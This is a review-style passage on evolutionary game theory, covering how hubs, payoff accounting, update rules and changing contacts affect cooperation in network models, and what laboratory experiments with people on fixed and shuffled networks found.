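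In Li and colleagues' simulations, cooperation on the right-hand star fell almost to zero, then the hub switched to cooperation and the whole star followed. A newly converted hub surrounded by defecting leaves earns only 1, from the other hub, while each leaf earns 1.5, so no leaf would normally copy it. The star could recover only because Li and colleagues let leaves occasionally copy other leaves at random, which gave the hub a few cooperating leaves to start from. In a full network, most players with few links have other neighbours who could have the same effect.

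To find out which players kept cooperation going, Jesús Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2007) sorted them into those who always cooperated once the population had settled, those who always defected and those who kept switching. Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2009), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma game in Random Scale-Free Graphs*, report that on Barabási–Albert networks the permanent cooperators form a single connected cluster held together by hubs. The cluster is stable because players copy only those who earn more than they do, and no defector next to the cluster earns more than the cooperators in it.

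Poncela and colleagues repeated the exercise on random scale-free networks of 4,000 players. They found fewer permanent cooperators than on Barabási–Albert networks or even standard random networks, and the permanent cooperators sometimes formed several separate clusters. For T between 1.2 and 1.9, most players kept switching between cooperation and defection, and these players supplied most of the cooperation. When a cluster breaks up, its members have more contact with defectors and get less help from each other, which would explain why cooperation falls when the links between hubs are random.

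*Robustness of cooperation on scale-free networks under continuous topological change* (2013) cites an earlier finding that cooperation on scale-free networks withstands the removal of random nodes but declines rapidly when the hubs, the nodes with the most links, are removed.

### Contributing to many groups

In 2008, Santos and Pacheco, with Marta Santos, extended the argument to public goods games. In their model, each player forms a group with its neighbours and also belongs to the groups that its neighbours form, so a player with k neighbours takes part in k + 1 games. They compared cooperators who contribute c to every game with cooperators who divide a single contribution c equally among their games. Scale-free networks helped cooperators in both cases, but much more when cooperators divided a fixed contribution.

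A hub gains more by defecting when cooperators pay a full contribution into every game than when they divide one contribution among their games. Suppose a hub has 20 neighbours, everyone else has three, everyone cooperates, c = 1 and r = 3. If cooperators pay into every game, the hub pays 21 in total and earns 42 after costs. By defecting it would earn 5.9 more, a gain of 14%. If cooperators divide one contribution, the hub pays 1 in total and earns 11.7 after costs. Defecting would then earn it only 0.28 more, or about 2%, so it has almost no reason to defect. It still earns far more than its neighbours, who therefore tend to copy it. Dividing a fixed contribution is a reasonable model of someone with a limited budget for charity, but not of someone who has to spend an hour at every meeting.

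### Which players the hubs are linked to

Li and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether unequal degrees were enough. They used a model in which nodes stop accepting links as they age. This model produces the same degree distribution as the Barabási–Albert model, but its network is a long chain of tightly knit clusters with the hubs far apart. The shortest path between two hubs (nodes with at least 50 links) passed through more than 100 other nodes on average, compared with slightly more than one on the Barabási–Albert network.

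With S and P again at 0, both networks had full cooperation for T up to 1.4. As T rose further, cooperation fell quickly on the chain-like network. At T = 2 and an average degree of four, the chain-like network had half as many cooperators as the Barabási–Albert network. With an average degree of eight, it had none, while about 40% of players on the Barabási–Albert network cooperated.

Li and colleagues explain this by inserting an ordinary player between the two hubs of their double star. This middle player sometimes copies the cooperating hub. It then earns 1 from that hub, while the defecting hub earns T from the middle player. The defecting hub has no reason to switch, and the middle player may soon copy it and defect again. The defecting hub never sees the cooperating hub's much higher income, so it can stay poor and keep defecting indefinitely.

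Clustering, the tendency of a player's neighbours to be neighbours of each other, does not explain the result. The chain-like network is highly clustered, yet Li and colleagues cite work by Assenza and colleagues in which more clustering increased cooperation on another kind of scale-free network. The effect of linking hubs together also has a limit. Rong and colleagues found in 2007 that cooperation broke down when they rearranged a scale-free network so that hubs were mostly linked to one another. Cooperating hubs kept their strategy more easily in networks where hubs were separated. Separation helps hubs keep whatever strategy they already have, so it can preserve either cooperation or defection, depending on the simulation.

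### Total income or income per game

In the earlier example, the cooperating hub with 20 neighbours earns 10 in total and the defector with three neighbours earns 3. But the hub averages only 10/20 = 0.5 per game, while the defector averages 3/3 = 1. If players compare averages, the hub may copy the defector, and the defector will not copy the hub.

The hub needs eight cooperating neighbours to earn more in total than this defector, and 14 to earn more per game. If each individual is equally likely to start as a cooperator or a defector, about 87% of hubs with 20 neighbours start with at least eight cooperating neighbours, but only about 6% start with at least 14.

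Soon after the 2005 paper appeared, Wu and colleagues tested the effect of averaging payoffs on Barabási–Albert networks. When players could copy only better earners, judged by averaged payoff, cooperation became very rare for T above 1.4. When they switched back to total payoffs and changed nothing else, cooperators dominated again. They also tried an imitate-the-best rule with averaged payoffs. Cooperators survived at every T but were scarce over much of the range, and the overall trend was similar on the regular network. Wu and colleagues concluded that the scale-free structure had no obvious advantage of its own.

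Whether a model should compare total or average payoffs depends on the situation. Totals are appropriate if people notice wealth and each contact brings in more of it. Averages are more realistic if people notice how well someone's dealings usually go, or if those with many contacts spend less time on each.

Naoki Masuda showed in 2007 that hubs can lose their advantage even when each player's payoffs are added up. Keeping up a contact takes time or money, so he charged each player a participation cost for every game. On a regular network, everyone pays the same amount, so the gaps between payoffs do not change. On a scale-free network, hubs pay far more than others because they play more games. In the example, a cost of 0.5 per game reduces the cooperating hub's income from 10 to 0 and the defector's from 3 to 1.5. Any cost above about 0.41 puts the defector ahead. In Masuda's simulations,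 even a fairly small participation cost removed the benefit of unequal degrees. Players with few contacts then earned the most, and others copied them instead of the hubs.

### Fixation on stars

Researchers who calculate fixation probabilities usually use averaged payoffs and weak selection. The star, a network in which every leaf's only neighbour is the hub, isolates the effect of a hub. Under death-birth updating, when the hub dies, the leaves compete to replace it. They have all received the same help from the hub, so a cooperating leaf's payoff is lower than a defecting leaf's by the cost c. When a leaf dies, the hub replaces it without competition. Because the cost can affect who wins but the benefit b cannot, selection cannot favour cooperation on a star.

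The theorem of Allen and colleagues, which uses the meeting times of random walks, gives the same answer. On a star, a walk alternates between the hub and a random leaf, so the two ends of a one-step walk have the same distribution as the two ends of a three-step walk. For a star with many leaves, the average meeting times are t_1 = 3, t_2 = 2 and t_3 = 3. The critical ratio t_2/(t_3 − t_1) is infinite because its denominator is zero.

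Now link the hubs of two stars with n leaves each. When n is large, a walker on a leaf and a walker on the same star's hub meet after 5 steps on average, and walkers on two leaves of the same star after 6. Walkers on different stars need about 2n steps, because one of them has to cross the single link between the hubs. A walker leaving a hub takes that link with probability of about 1/n, so each departure from a hub adds about 2n × 1/n = 2 to the average meeting time. Half of all walks start at a hub, so walks of one, two and three steps leave a hub 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times on average. Therefore

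t_1 = 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 6,

t_2 = ½ × 0 + ½ × 6 + 1 × 2 = 5,

t_3 = 5 + 1.5 × 2 = 8.

In t_2, the 0 comes from walks that start at a hub and return to it, and the 6 comes from walks from one leaf to another. The critical ratio is 5/(8 − 6) = 2.5. With 50 leaves on each star, the exact formula gives 2.54.

The condition 2b > 5c is equivalent to 2(b − c) > 3c. The right-hand side is what cooperators lose in competition with defectors on their own star, where the benefits cancel. The left-hand side is what they gain once one star cooperates and the other defects. Members of the cooperating star then earn b − c per game, while almost everyone on the other star earns nothing. Cooperators on a single star have only the loss, because there is no other star to compete with.

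Allen and colleagues calculated critical ratios for several networks made from stars. The values below are for stars with very many leaves.

| Network | Average degree | Critical ratio (b/c)* |
|---|---|---|
| Single star | 2 | infinite |
| Two stars, linked hub to hub | 2 | 2.5 |
| Two stars, linked leaf to leaf | 2 | 2.8 |
| Two stars, linked leaf to hub | 2 | 3 |
| One star whose leaves are also linked in pairs | 3 | 8 |
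| Many stars, with every hub linked to every other hub | 2 | 1.5 |

On a large ring, where everyone also has two neighbours, the critical ratio is 2. Most of these networks with hubs are therefore worse for cooperation than a regular network with the same average degree. The exception is the network of four or more stars, where the ratio falls below 2 because a cooperating star has more defecting stars to compete with.

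Such favourable arrangements seem to be rare. Allen and colleagues also calculated the critical ratio for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 nodes, generated by ten models. Selection could favour cooperation on 71% of them, and the critical ratio was higher than the average degree on each of these.

Tomohiko Konno's approximation helps explain why hubs raise the ratio. It replaces k in the rule b/c > k with the average degree of a random person's neighbour. Neighbours tend to have more links than average, since people with many links are neighbours of many others. If half the population has two links and half has six, the average degree is 4, but in a randomly linked network three quarters of neighbours have six links, so the average neighbour has 5. In a random scale-free network the size of the one in the 2006 simulations, the average neighbour would have roughly 11 links, although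 the average degree is 4. Allen and colleagues found the approximation reasonable for many networks, but the exact ratio varied considerably between networks with the same average neighbour degree.

The effect was smaller in the real networks examined. For 5,253 people in the Framingham Heart Study, linked by family, friendship and work, the average degree is 6.5 and the critical ratio is 7.96, compared with 6.5 for a regular network of the same size and average degree. For 4,039 Facebook users with an average degree of 43.7, the critical ratio is 48.5, compared with 44.6 for the equivalent regular network. These networks differ from regular ones in more than their hubs, so the gaps do not isolate the effect of unequal degrees.

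### Where the assumptions differ

The two groups of researchers usually differ in all of the following ways.

| | Simulations of the equilibrium share | Calculations of fixation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Half cooperators, placed at random | One cooperator among defectors |
| Strength of selection | Players copy only those who earn more | Payoffs only slightly bias copying |
| Payoffs | Accumulated | Usually averaged |
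| Usual game | Prisoner's dilemma with S = P = 0 | Donation game |
| Measure of success | Long-run share of cooperators | Whether the chance of takeover exceeds 1/N |

How payoffs are counted can change the result even if everything else stays the same. Allen and colleagues give a version of their formula for accumulated payoffs, and for two stars joined at their hubs it yields a critical ratio that approaches 1, instead of 2.5, as the number of leaves grows. When payoffs accumulate, a cooperating hub with n cooperating leaves earns about n(b − c), while the hub of a defecting star earns almost nothing. This advantage grows with n and outweighs what cooperators lose within their own star. A single star still has an infinite critical ratio, because each leaf has only one link, so adding up its payoffs changes nothing.

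The starting state matters because hubs promote cooperation only when cooperators are already common. With b = 3 and c = 1, a lone cooperator on a hub with 20 neighbours earns −20, so nobody has a reason to copy it. With a half-and-half start, many hubs have enough cooperating neighbours to be the richest players in their neighbourhood. Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012) report in *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks* that when people play the prisoner's dilemma on a network with very unequal degrees, the share of cooperators in the whole population changes as it would in a coordination game, while on a network with equal degrees cooperators and defectors tend to coexist. In a coordination game, a strategy can succeed from a half-and-half start but have little chance when it begins with one person, as in the stag hunt in a well-mixed population.

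In *Intermediate Levels of Network Heterogeneity Provide the Best Evolutionary Outcomes*, Pinheiro and Hartmann (2017) varied how unequal the degrees were. Their results suggest that large networks need some inequality for cooperation to succeed, but that an intermediate amount works best.

It also matters which players cooperate at the start. Poncela and colleagues used an approximation that treats all players with the same degree alike. In this approximation, cooperation persisted when everyone above a certain degree began as a cooperator, but the approximation did not reproduce the level of cooperation in simulations where the initial cooperators were chosen at random. A single newcomer at a random node will probably have few links. Under neutral drift with death-birth updating, its chance of taking over the network is proportional to its degree. On a star with 100 leaves, a newcomer at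 the hub takes over half the time and a newcomer on a leaf one time in 200.

Strong selection matters because a defecting hub that becomes poor loses its influence only if people stop copying poor neighbours. Under weak selection, they copy a poor hub almost as readily as a rich one. Wu and colleagues' results with their third rule are consistent with this, although they used averaged payoffs. The rule sometimes let players copy a neighbour who earned less, and cooperators then died out once T passed a threshold. The more often players made such mistakes, the lower this threshold was.

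Strong selection can also leave a permanent core of cooperators alongside permanent defectors, and fixation probabilities then provide little information, as in the snowdrift game. Neither approach shows how people behave, but laboratory experiments have since tested whether hubs make them more cooperative. Other models let the links change during play.

### Hubs that use information differently

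*Dynamical heterogeneity reverses structural suppression of cooperation* (Wang, 2026) keeps averaged payoffs and weak selection, under which hubs usually harm cooperation, but lets players differ in how they choose strategies. Each player i gives personal information a weight θ_i between 0 and 1, and a higher weight makes the player more likely to keep its current strategy. Each player also consults s_i randomly chosen neighbours, which Wang calls the amount of social information. If θ_i is 0 for every player and everyone consults all their neighbours, the rule is death-birth updating.

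The two quantities affect who competes with whom. As on regular networks, cooperators do better when their competitors are two steps away. When a player with d neighbours consults s of them, those s compete to be copied, and they are two steps from one another. In Wang's formula, the strength of this competition is proportional to

d(s − 1) / [s(d − 1)].

For a hub with 20 neighbours, this is 0 if it consults one neighbour, 0.53 if it consults two, 0.84 if it consults five and 1 if it consults all 20. A hub that consults only one neighbour creates no competition between players two steps apart. Cooperators do better the more neighbours the hub consults.

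Wang then kept the total amount of social information fixed and looked for the best way to distribute it. On scale-free networks, the critical ratio was lowest when players with more links consulted more neighbours. The worst distribution raised the ratio and could make selection favour spite. On a regular network, the differences between distributions were small, and giving every player the same amount worked best.

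If everyone has the same degree, giving more weight to personal information makes cooperation harder, because players compare themselves more with their immediate neighbours. On scale-free networks, cooperation spread more easily when the best-connected players gave the most weight to personal information, provided that the average weight was not too low. When Wang kept the weight high for players with few links and raised it only for hubs, the critical ratio first rose and then fell. At very high hub weights, it was lower than when hubs ignored personal information altogether. Wang does not derive this result analytically, but a plausible explanation is that a hub that rarely changes its strategy gives its neighbours time to copy it, so each hub ends up among players who share its strategy, whether cooperation or defection.

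Most of these comparisons are between ways of distributing information on the same network. They show that hubs can be much less harmful than under ordinary death-birth updating, but they do not show that scale-free networks are generally better than regular ones.

Wang also looked for the pattern in data from GitHub, a site where programmers work on shared code. The network had 464,853 developers, linked by their collaboration over seven days in February 2025, and the hubs were the 5% with the most links. Wang counted work on other people's projects the next day as cooperation. Wang measured social information as the number of direct collaborators whose work a developer had starred or reviewed that day. For personal information, Wang combined how consistently developers behaved across projects with how often they rejected code from outsiders.

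Cooperation among a hub's neighbours averaged 0.327 when the hub had consulted no collaborators and had a low weight on personal information. It averaged 0.375 with a high weight alone, 0.444 with social information (from consulting collaborators) alone and 0.544 with both. After Wang adjusted for degree, recent activity and project owner, the weight on personal information still predicted cooperation, but the effect of social information was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The data are also observational, and they don't show that neighbours cooperated because they copied the hub. Developers who behave consistently and turn down outsiders' code may simply run established projects that attract active contributors.

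## Experiments with people on fixed networks

The models so far assume that people copy neighbours who earn more. Experiments can test both this assumption and whether a fixed network helps people cooperate. In most of them, students or online workers play a prisoner's dilemma with several neighbours for real money, choosing one action per round for all neighbours. In the control condition, the experimenters move everyone to a new position after each round. Players keep the same number of neighbours, but cooperators can no longer stay together. Shuffling also prevents players from rewarding or punishing particular neighbours, so either effect could explain a difference between the two conditions.

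### How people change strategy on a lattice

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, divided 400 students into groups of 16, each on a 4 × 4 lattice with four neighbours per player. Mutual cooperation paid each player €0.30 and mutual defection €0.10. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned €0.40 and the cooperator nothing. This is a donation game with b = 0.30 and c = 0.10, with €0.10 added to every payoff. Fifteen groups kept the same neighbours for 25 rounds, and ten groups changed positions every round. Cooperation started at 70.0% with fixed neighbours and 70.6% with shuffled ones, then fell in both conditions without a significant difference between them.

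At the start, 62% of decisions matched the imitate-the-best rule. The share that did not match, initially 38%, shrank by about 4% of its value per round. In some of these decisions, players switched to a strategy that none of their neighbours was using. Cooperators whose four neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 28% of the time, based on only 45 cases. Defectors whose neighbours all defected switched to cooperation 25% of the time, based on 1,400 cases. Such switches break up clusters from the inside. When Traulsen and colleagues simulated players who mixed imitation with the same amount of random choice, cooperation declined much as it had in the experiment, and fixed neighbours made almost no difference.

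Players switched strategies more often when the best-paid neighbour with the opposite strategy was further ahead of them in payoff, and this effect was strong enough that results for weak selection may not apply.

Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, followed Nowak and May's simulations more closely. They put 169 students on a 13 × 13 lattice, where each played with eight neighbours. Mutual cooperation paid 7 cents, defecting on a cooperator paid 10 cents, and anyone who met a defector got nothing. In Nowak and May's units, these payoffs are T = 1.43 and S = P = 0. The same students played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, 60 with shuffled neighbours and 58 in new fixed positions.

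Cooperation began above 50% in the first part and declined for about 25 rounds. It fluctuated around 20% in the second part, while neighbours changed, then rose to 32% at the start of the third part and fell again. Fixed neighbours encouraged people to try cooperating, but cooperation settled at about the same level as with shuffled neighbours. When Grujić and colleagues simulated imitate-the-best with the same lattice and payoffs, cooperation always ended at zero or close to 100%.

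More than 70% of the students' choices matched imitate-the-best, but this is weak evidence that they followed the rule. The match was about as good when the researchers randomly reassigned the students' sequences of choices to other positions on the lattice, which they did a thousand times. In the final questionnaire, no student wrote that they had copied their most successful neighbour.

Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, applied the same check to the data from the 400 students. About 75% of choices matched the rule, only slightly more than in the reshuffled data, though here the difference was statistically significant. The match was high because defection almost always earned the most in a neighbourhood, so anyone who defected appeared to be copying the best neighbour. The researchers also found no significant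 difference in how people changed strategy with fixed and shuffled neighbours. In their simulations, a lattice increased cooperation only if players imitated the best neighbour and almost never switched strategy at random.

### Five networks with the same number of neighbours

If people cooperate when their neighbours do, groups of friends who all know each other might keep one another cooperating. Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, tested this idea with workers recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each experiment had 24 people, each with five neighbours. The five networks ranged from four separate groups of six, with everyone linked to everyone else in their group, to a random network with very few triangles. The study compared these networks with one another and had no shuffled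 condition.

Players received 10 points in each of ten rounds and chose how many to contribute. Each point contributed returned 0.4 points to the contributor and gave 0.4 to each neighbour, so the contributor lost 0.6 and the neighbours gained 2 in total. Over 23 experiments, average contributions declined similarly on all five networks, with no significant difference in any round. Suri and Watts also re-examined a 2007 study in which Alessandra Cassar reported differences between networks of 18 players. Most of the difference was already present in the first 20 of 80 rounds, and they attribute it to how cooperative the groups happened to be at the start.

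In 30 further experiments, computers played four of the 24 positions and always contributed either everything or nothing. On four of the five networks, each person had exactly one computer as a neighbour. People contributed more when next to a full contributor and less when next to a non-contributor. Triangles made the people in them behave more alike, but this could lower contributions as easily as raise them, so dense groups had no overall advantage.

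Suri and Watts then put the full contributors in adjacent pairs to see whether generosity would spread. People with two full contributors as neighbours contributed more than people with none. They contributed less than people with one, perhaps because generous neighbours make free-riding more tempting. People two steps away did not contribute more than usual. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (2013) also reports that both cooperation and selfishness spread between neighbours when networks are relatively fixed.

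### A lattice compared with a network with hubs

*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) tested the prediction that hubs greatly increase cooperation. On one day in December 2011, 1,229 students aged 17 and 18 played at 42 schools in Aragón, Spain. The researchers placed 625 of them on a 25 × 25 lattice with four neighbours each, and 604 on a network where the number of neighbours followed a power law from 2 to 16. Students received 7 for mutual cooperation, 10 for defecting on a cooperator and 0 for meeting a defector, the same proportions as in the 13 × 13 experiment. They played 51 rounds with fixed neighbours, then 59 with shuffled neighbours.

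On both networks, cooperation fell quickly from about 60% to about 40%, then slowly to about 30%. The two curves were almost identical. With shuffled neighbours, cooperation was at these low levels from the first round. *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (2023) also reported a decline on fixed networks. Groups began with 69.5% cooperation on average, and those on fixed networks ended at 42.8% after 15 rounds.

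The comparison is a limited test of the effect of hubs because the screen showed each neighbour's payoff per link, not the total, to avoid revealing how many neighbours anyone had. In simulations, hubs help mainly when players compare total earnings, which the students could not see. But the students did not react to the payoffs they could see either, since the largest difference in payoff per link within a student's neighbourhood did not predict that student's next choice.

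### Conditional cooperation and why degree matters little

The number of neighbours who had cooperated and the student's own previous choice predicted what the student did next. Grujić and colleagues had found this pattern in 2010 and called it moody conditional cooperation. After cooperating, people were more likely to cooperate again if more of their neighbours had cooperated, and the chance was above 50% when at least three of the eight had. After defecting, they were unlikely to cooperate, and slightly less likely the more cooperators they saw.

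In the first part of the 2010 experiment, 125 of the 169 students were conditional cooperators, 41 always or mostly defected, and three always or mostly cooperated. By the third part, there were 91 conditional cooperators, 69 defectors and nine cooperators. Average earnings were similar for all three types, especially in the third part, so players had little reason to change type.

A short calculation shows why such behaviour makes the shape of the network almost irrelevant. Let x be the share of people who cooperate in one round. Suppose that a player who sees a fraction f of neighbours cooperate will cooperate next time with probability p₀ + p₁f after cooperating and q₀ − q₁f after defecting. If neighbours cooperate about as often as anyone else, f averages x for a player with two neighbours and for a player with 16. The share in the next round is then

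x′ = x(p₀ + p₁x) + (1 − x)(q₀ − q₁x).

The number of neighbours does not appear in the equation, so the degree distribution does not affect the predicted level of cooperation. With the illustrative values p₀ = q₀ = 0.3, p₁ = 0.5 and q₁ = 0.15, cooperation falls from 60% to 44%, 36% and 33% in successive rounds and settles at 32%. A player at a hub sees a fraction of cooperating neighbours that fluctuates less, but responds to the same average.

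This calculation ignores any tendency of cooperators to be neighbours. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) accounts for this tendency by simulating mixtures of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators. Cooperation was the same in a well-mixed population as on very different networks. This prediction came before the results from Aragón, so their agreement is more convincing than if the model had been fitted afterwards. The model did not predict the slow decline in cooperation in later rounds, which Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues think came from conditional cooperators gradually giving up and defecting.

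The argument holds only if people respond to the fraction of their neighbours who cooperate. If they responded to a fixed number instead, such as three, hubs would cooperate more than others. In Aragón, students with two, three and four neighbours all showed the moody pattern, and cooperation did not vary significantly with degree. There were too few hubs to estimate their behaviour precisely.

It is less clear why people behave this way. In the 2010 experiment, conditional cooperators who had just cooperated responded to their neighbours' cooperation by cooperating more when neighbours were fixed, but less when neighbours changed. Grujić and colleagues took this as a sign of direct reciprocity, since there is no point in rewarding people who have already moved away. But in the data from the 400 students, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues found the same moody pattern whether neighbours were fixed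 or shuffled, and reciprocity towards particular neighbours cannot explain this. One relevant difference between the studies is that the students in 2010 had already played 47 rounds together before the shuffling began, whereas the 400 students each experienced only one condition.

Reinforcement learning is another possible explanation. Players tend to repeat an action after a good payoff and switch after a disappointing one. With four neighbours and the Aragón payoffs, a cooperator earns 28 if all the neighbours cooperate and a defector earns 40, so both are likely to repeat their action. If only one neighbour cooperates, they earn 7 and 10, and both are more likely to switch. When more neighbours cooperate, cooperators are therefore more likely to continue cooperating and defectors are less likely to return to cooperation, which is the moody pattern. Players need to notice only their own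 payoffs to behave this way.

*Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) compares several learning rules and finds that only reinforcement learning reproduces all the experimental results. *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* (2016) also derives the pattern from reinforcement learning and finds that population structure makes little difference. However, *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) fits the data from Aragón with a model in which players weigh their own gain against conformity to a norm, so the choices alone don't show which process produced them.

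### Stable cooperation when b/c exceeds the number of neighbours

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, suspected that earlier experiments had found no benefit because their payoffs did not meet the condition b/c > k, where k is the number of neighbours. They placed people on a ring, each linked to the nearest one, two or three people on each side (k = 2, 4 or 6). A cooperator gave up 10 points per neighbour (c = 10), and each neighbour received b points. After each round, everyone saw their neighbours' choices and payoffs.

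In the first experiment, 109 people recruited at Yale played 50 rounds with two neighbours each (k = 2) and a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 6. Positions were fixed in seven sessions and shuffled in six. Cooperation did not decline significantly with fixed positions but fell with shuffled ones. In the second half of the game, it was significantly higher with fixed positions (P = 0.039).

The second experiment used 1,163 online workers and all nine combinations of k = 2, 4 or 6 with b/c = 2, 4 or 6. Each session lasted 15 rounds, and each combination had four sessions of about 24 people. Cooperation stabilised in the second half of the session in the three combinations with b/c > k but kept falling in the other six, and the gap in the final round was significant (P = 0.002). The gap remained when the researchers controlled for b/c, so the high benefit alone did not explain it. Cooperation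 also declined in the three combinations with b/c > k when the researchers shuffled the neighbours.

When b/c > k, cooperators formed clusters, as the theory predicts. They had a significantly larger fraction of cooperating neighbours than defectors did, and defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators. Cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched to defection only 5.1% of the time, compared with 14.1% in the unfavourable combinations.

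### Comparing the designs

To compare games that are not donation games, Rand and colleagues replace b/c with

(T + R − S − P) / (T + P − R − S),

which equals b/c in the donation game. The payoffs of 7, 10 and 0 give 17/3, or 5.67. For the experiment of Suri and Watts, Rand and colleagues calculate a ratio of 2.67. With five neighbours, the payoffs in the instructions give 2/0.6, or 3.3, which is also below the threshold of 5.

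| Experiment | Neighbours (k) | Benefit-to-cost ratio | Ratio above k? | Cooperation with fixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 4 | 3 | No | Fell, as with shuffled neighbours |
| Grujić and colleagues, 2010 | 8 | 5.67 | No | Fell to about the shuffled level |
| Suri and Watts | 5 | 3.3 | No | Fell on all five networks |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 4 | 5.67 | Yes | Fell to about 30% |
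| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, network with hubs | 3.13 on average | 5.67 | Yes | Fell to about 30% |
| Rand and colleagues, Yale | 2 | 6 | Yes | Stable, and higher than with shuffled neighbours |
| Rand and colleagues, online | 2 or 4 | 4 or 6 | Yes | Stable in the second half |
| Rand and colleagues, online | 2, 4 or 6 | 2, 4 or 6 | No | Continued to fall |

The threshold accounts for the first three failures but not for the largest experiment. On the network with hubs, the average degree is too low a threshold, but Konno's approximation, which uses the average degree of a neighbour, gives only about 4.6 for this distribution. Rand and colleagues point out that each network in Aragón was run once, which gives only two independent observations. They also suggest that teenagers may experiment more than older players. This spontaneous switching raises the ratio that cooperation needs. At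 a switching rate of 5.1%, the threshold for k = 4 is 4.99, so a somewhat higher rate could push it above 5.67. This could explain the result, but the switching rate may itself depend on the game. Rand and colleagues suggest that the students on the 4 × 4 lattices switched so often because they correctly saw that conditions were bad for cooperation. If so, switching is partly a result of failed cooperation and cannot fully explain it.

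An experiment by Oliver Kirchkamp and Rosemarie Nagel also met the condition, with b/c = 5 and k = 4, but found no stable cooperation. Their players had to work out the payoffs during play, which probably made them experiment a lot. In Suri and Watts's experiment, players could not see what their neighbours earned, so they could not have copied the best-paid neighbour even with better payoffs. A 2021 review, *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, adds that the number and position of the initial cooperators may also matter.

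Even where b/c > k predicts the outcome, people may not be copying successful neighbours. Rand and colleagues note that under this condition a cooperator needs only one cooperating neighbour to avoid a loss, since b exceeds the total cost kc. Conditional cooperators who only want to avoid a loss might keep cooperating for that reason. But in the experiments that paid 7, 10 and 0, cooperators could never lose money, and with one cooperating neighbour they earned more than they would have if everyone had defected. Cooperation still declined, so avoiding a loss cannot be the whole explanation.

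Reciprocity can produce a similar threshold. Suppose a person's chance of cooperating rises linearly, by s in total, as the fraction of their neighbours who cooperate goes from 0 to 1. One person's cooperation then raises each neighbour's chance by s/k. Cooperating costs kc and brings back k × (s/k) × b = sb in the next round, so it pays on that round's return alone if b/c > k/s. Since s is at most 1, this threshold is at least k. Having few neighbours and a high benefit therefore helps reciprocity pay as well as favouring clustering. Rand and colleagues argue that repeated play cannot be enough by itself, because cooperation failed in earlier experiments that also had fixed partners. But in most of those experiments the benefit was too low for this kind of reciprocity to pay, and shuffling removes both clusters and reciprocity.

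The order of conditions also makes some of these comparisons less reliable. In Aragón and on the 13 × 13 lattice, the same students played with fixed neighbours first, so their low cooperation with shuffled neighbours partly reflects earlier disappointment. The 4 × 4 experiments and those of Rand and colleagues used different people for each condition, so their opposite results are the best evidence that a fixed network can help people cooperate under some payoffs and not others. However, the Aragón results show that a ratio above k does not guarantee that a fixed network will help.

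## Contacts that change over time

When experimenters move players to new positions after every round, the network changes over time. Outside the laboratory, colleagues meet on some days and not on others, and patients come and go on a hospital ward, mostly for reasons unrelated to who cooperates. In the models below, links appear and disappear on a schedule that players cannot influence, unlike in models where players drop partners who defect.

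Researchers often take the timing of contacts from real life, using phones or badges that log who is near whom. They divide the record into consecutive time windows of length Δt and link two people in a window if they met at least once during it. The network for one window is called a snapshot, and the whole sequence is a temporal network. Short windows give sparse snapshots. A single window covering the whole record gives a static network, which is the baseline for comparison.

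A model also needs a rate at which people change strategy. Let g be the number of rounds played on each snapshot. In every round, people play with their current neighbours, and then some or all of them may update their strategies. If g = 1, contacts change after every round. If g is very large, strategies have almost settled before contacts change.

### Opposite results from similar data

Cardillo, Petri and colleagues (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics of time-resolved social interactions*, concluded that changing contacts favour defection. They ran simulations on two records of who was near whom. In one, phones carried by 100 students and staff at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology logged who was nearby every five minutes for about six months. In the other, 78 people at a conference carried similar devices for four days. Half the simulated players began as cooperators. Players played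 with everyone near them in each scan and added up their payoffs. At the end of each time window, they updated their strategies once by pairwise comparison, and their payoffs were reset to zero.

Cooperation increased as the interval between updates grew. With the MIT data, it reached the level of the static network when updates were two months apart. At short intervals, defection spread even in the harmony game, where cooperating is better whatever the partner does. In one version, with R = 1, T = 0.9, S = 0.2 and P = 0, cooperators always earn more than defectors in a well-mixed population. But if a cooperator and a defector have contact only with each other, the cooperator earns 0.2 per game and the defector 0.9. After one game, at Cardillo and colleagues' selection strength (β = 1), the cooperator switches strategy with probability 0.67 and the defector with probability 0.33.

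Over a short window, the people in the real contact networks split into many small, isolated groups whose membership changed slowly. Cardillo and colleagues found that the level of cooperation closely followed the size of the largest connected part of the network, which grew as the window lengthened.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Evolution of cooperation on temporal networks*, reached the opposite conclusion. They used face-to-face contacts at a scientific conference, in an office building and at a French high school in two different years. Players faced the mild prisoner's dilemma with S = P = 0 and copied only neighbours who earned more, the same rule as in the 2006 simulations of scale-free networks. After a million rounds, the researchers measured the share of cooperators over another 2,000.

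In all four datasets, the temporal network had more cooperators than the static one at almost every T over a broad range of g. This was true even with the shortest windows, when each snapshot had few links. The only exception was when g was small. The main result also held in the stag hunt, the snowdrift game and a prisoner's dilemma with S below P, and when players updated one at a time or sometimes copied neighbours who earned less.

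Li, Zhou and colleagues obtained similar results with artificial networks of 1,000 players with an average degree of ten, in which each snapshot contained a random fraction of the links. Temporal scale-free networks had more cooperators than temporal random networks, as in the static simulations that start with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors.

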